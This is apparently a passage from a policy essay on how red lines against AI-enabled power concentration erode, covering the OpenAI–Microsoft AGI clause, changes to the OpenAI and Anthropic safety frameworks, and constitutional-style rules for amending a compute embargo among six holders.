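Coup rules also tend to miss presidents who stay in power by legal means. The African Union's charter covers constitutional amendments that undermine democratic changes of government, but the union has suspended countries almost entirely in response to military takeovers. When President Tandja overrode Niger's term limit in 2009, the West African regional bloc suspended the country, but the African Union did so only after soldiers had removed him. Tanks outside a palace are easier to recognise as crossing a red line than a court judgment is, and an actor seeking dominance through AI is more likely to use legal means than military force.

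### Microsoft, OpenAI and artificial general intelligence

From 2019 until 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a line of this kind in their partnership. OpenAI offered Microsoft its "pre-AGI technologies" to sell, but once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology. Willison (2026) traces the clause through its versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

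OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The board was to decide when the company had reached it. That definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars, because nobody had specified which work counted or how to compare a system with a human.

The companies therefore changed the measure. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, they agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, though someone still has to forecast whether a system can generate that much. Profit is also a poor measure of danger, because an executive who kept a model private to seize power might never earn anything from it.

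In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This was an improvement, since OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But the same agreement made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030 even if the panel never met.

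On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they amended their agreement and removed most of what depended on that definition and process. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead. OpenAI also gained permission to offer all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

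Both companies had good commercial reasons to drop the clause. It could have led to an enormous lawsuit, and each received something in return. But OpenAI had presented the exclusion of AGI from its commercial deals as part of its mission to benefit all of humanity. If the clause protected the public, the two companies agreed to end a protection that was for other people.

They also ended it without using any of the four moves. A line becomes useless once crossing it has no consequences, even if its number, measure, definition and judge stay the same. The five holders should make cancelling the embargo as hard as raising the line.

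### Company frameworks that loosen

AI companies write, interpret and amend their own safety frameworks, so one organisation can make all four moves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safeguards.

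The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list and left it to OpenAI's rules for using its products. This might be reasonable for ordinary misuse, since nobody had found a good test for dangerous persuasion. It is less reassuring if the danger is a company or government seeking power, because persuasion would be one of its most useful tools and it could exempt itself from rules for customers.

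OpenAI also added a provision that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic had adopted a similar provision in October 2024, under which "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk the world already faced. It promised to acknowledge that risk openly and to press the US government for regulation. Mengesha considers this the right kind of mechanism because it is conditional and public, but objects that it relaxes a commitment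 without reducing the harm.

The objection gets stronger when several companies adopt the same provision. If each of five companies independently has a 10 percent chance of passing a threshold without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. If the other four then relax their safeguards too, each company's safeguards depend on the least careful of the five. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only slows this decline.

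In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models from theft, about a week before it first applied that standard to a new model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by certain employees who already had access to systems that handle the model. Anthropic could reasonably argue that stopping every trusted insider is extremely hard and that outside criminals were the more urgent threat. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Insiders are also the main concern for anyone worried about a seizure of power.

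A much larger change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's policy. The company dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. It now separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

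Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. The same reasoning keeps each of the five holders from starting an embargo without partners. Critics replied that competition was the pressure the promise was supposed to withstand. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, understood the decision but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

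Anthropic's later behaviour partly supports its side of the argument. Under the looser policy, it let METR investigate, announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, and delayed its next pretraining run. A company can evidently show restraint without having promised to. But the other holders can plan only around what they expect a company to do, and a written promise is a better guide to that than nine months of good behaviour.

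### Telling an honest update from erosion

Some changes to a line are necessary. Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less meaningful each year, which is why EU law lets the Commission amend the EU's threshold. If the five holders could never revise their measure, the sixth could eventually dominate them without crossing the line.

The timing of a proposed change helps somewhat in judging it. Suppose that three in ten proposals are self-serving, and that 80 percent of those come when some holder is close to the line. If only 15 percent of honest proposals come at such a moment, a proposal made then has about a 70 percent chance of being self-serving. But people often discover that a test is badly designed only when they first have to apply it. If half of the honest proposals also come when a holder is close to the line, the chance falls to 41 percent. Suspicious timing is therefore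 more often a reason to examine a proposal closely than to accuse its proposer of self-interest.

It also helps to see whom the change would burden. A holder that proposes a stricter line for itself is more believable than one that proposes a looser line. This evidence is imperfect, because a large company may welcome a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. The five could ask the sixth whether it would still want the new definition if that definition applied first to its strongest competitor, and then make the change on that condition.

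The reason given for changing a line also matters. Inspectors can check a claim such as "our old test counted rented chips twice." "The race has become more intense" is harder to accept as grounds for loosening the line, because the holders drew it with an intense race in mind. If they record their reason for choosing 25 percent when they set the line, they can later check whether that reason still holds.

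### Rules for changing the rules

The most obvious protection is to let only those whom the line protects change it. The five could require four of their five votes to raise the line or weaken the embargo, and give the sixth no vote, so it would have to persuade almost all of them. Since any of the five might be the next to approach the line, a better rule would suspend the vote of any holder within five points of it.

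Consent is a weaker protection where people cannot freely refuse. In Rwanda in 2015, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame run again, and a referendum then approved the change with 98.9 percent of the vote. A holder that depends on the sixth for its chips may not be much freer to refuse than those voters were. A secret ballot would help here too.

Notice periods give opponents time to organise. Suppose any loosening takes effect only after twelve months. The sixth holder reaches 25 percent about four months into its rise, so even if it proposed a higher line on the first day, it would cross the old one about eight months before the new one applied. A stricter line should take effect sooner, because the holders may need it urgently after a breakthrough in algorithms.

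El Salvador used to require two legislatures to approve a constitutional amendment, which created a long notice period. The amendment that let a single legislature change the constitution followed that rule, passing through two legislatures over nine months. The rule for amending the agreement therefore needs at least as much protection as the line, and someone has to be ready to act during the notice period.

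A fixed expiry date has its own problem, which Finke discusses for treaties that cap training compute. If developers expect governments to let a cap lapse, they can spend the last months preparing to exceed it. Tying the cap's end to progress in safety research avoids this but gives companies a reason to meet the letter of the condition and ignore its purpose. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by single members, and even that could lead to disputes. For example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

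A change could also apply only to later cases. Under the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election, so members cannot immediately raise their own salaries. The holders could likewise delay a higher line by two years for anyone who had more than 20 percent at the time of the vote. That would remove most of the sixth's reason to campaign for a higher line.

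The same principle can do harm when the new rule is stricter. Presidents who adopted a new constitution often argued that its term limit covered only future terms. Versteeg and colleagues found eight cases in which presidents used this argument, three of them in support of another method, and every time they gained the right to run. In Senegal, however, voters were angry enough to defeat President Abdoulaye Wade in the 2012 election. A stricter line on computing power should therefore count the chips a holder already owns, perhaps giving the holder a few months to sell the excess.

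The five can also make redefinition less tempting. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a term out of office. Vladimir Putin obeyed such a limit in 2008 but kept control as prime minister under a loyal successor, so the temporary exit must bring a real loss of power. This is another reason to end the embargo promptly once the sixth's share falls, provided the sixth has not just moved its chips to a friendly company.

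Finally, somebody needs the authority to look past a red line's wording. In 2011 Guatemala's first lady, Sandra Torres, divorced the president because the constitution barred his close relatives from running to succeed him. The country's highest courts kept her off the ballot because the divorce was plainly a way around the rule. But in 2009 judges in Nicaragua used a similar freedom to lift President Daniel Ortega's term limit, holding that constitutional values took precedence over specific rules and that the limit violated the value of equality.

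The holders could get the benefit of the Guatemalan decision without the risk of the Nicaraguan one by letting a panel use this judgement only to find a breach, never to excuse one. The panel could find that the sixth had crossed the line in substance, for example through a sham partnership, even though its official share was 22 percent, but it could not excuse a holder whose share was 26 percent. Holders below the line would be a little less certain of their safety, so the panel should have to publish its reasons and give the holder a short time to undo the arrangement before the embargo began.
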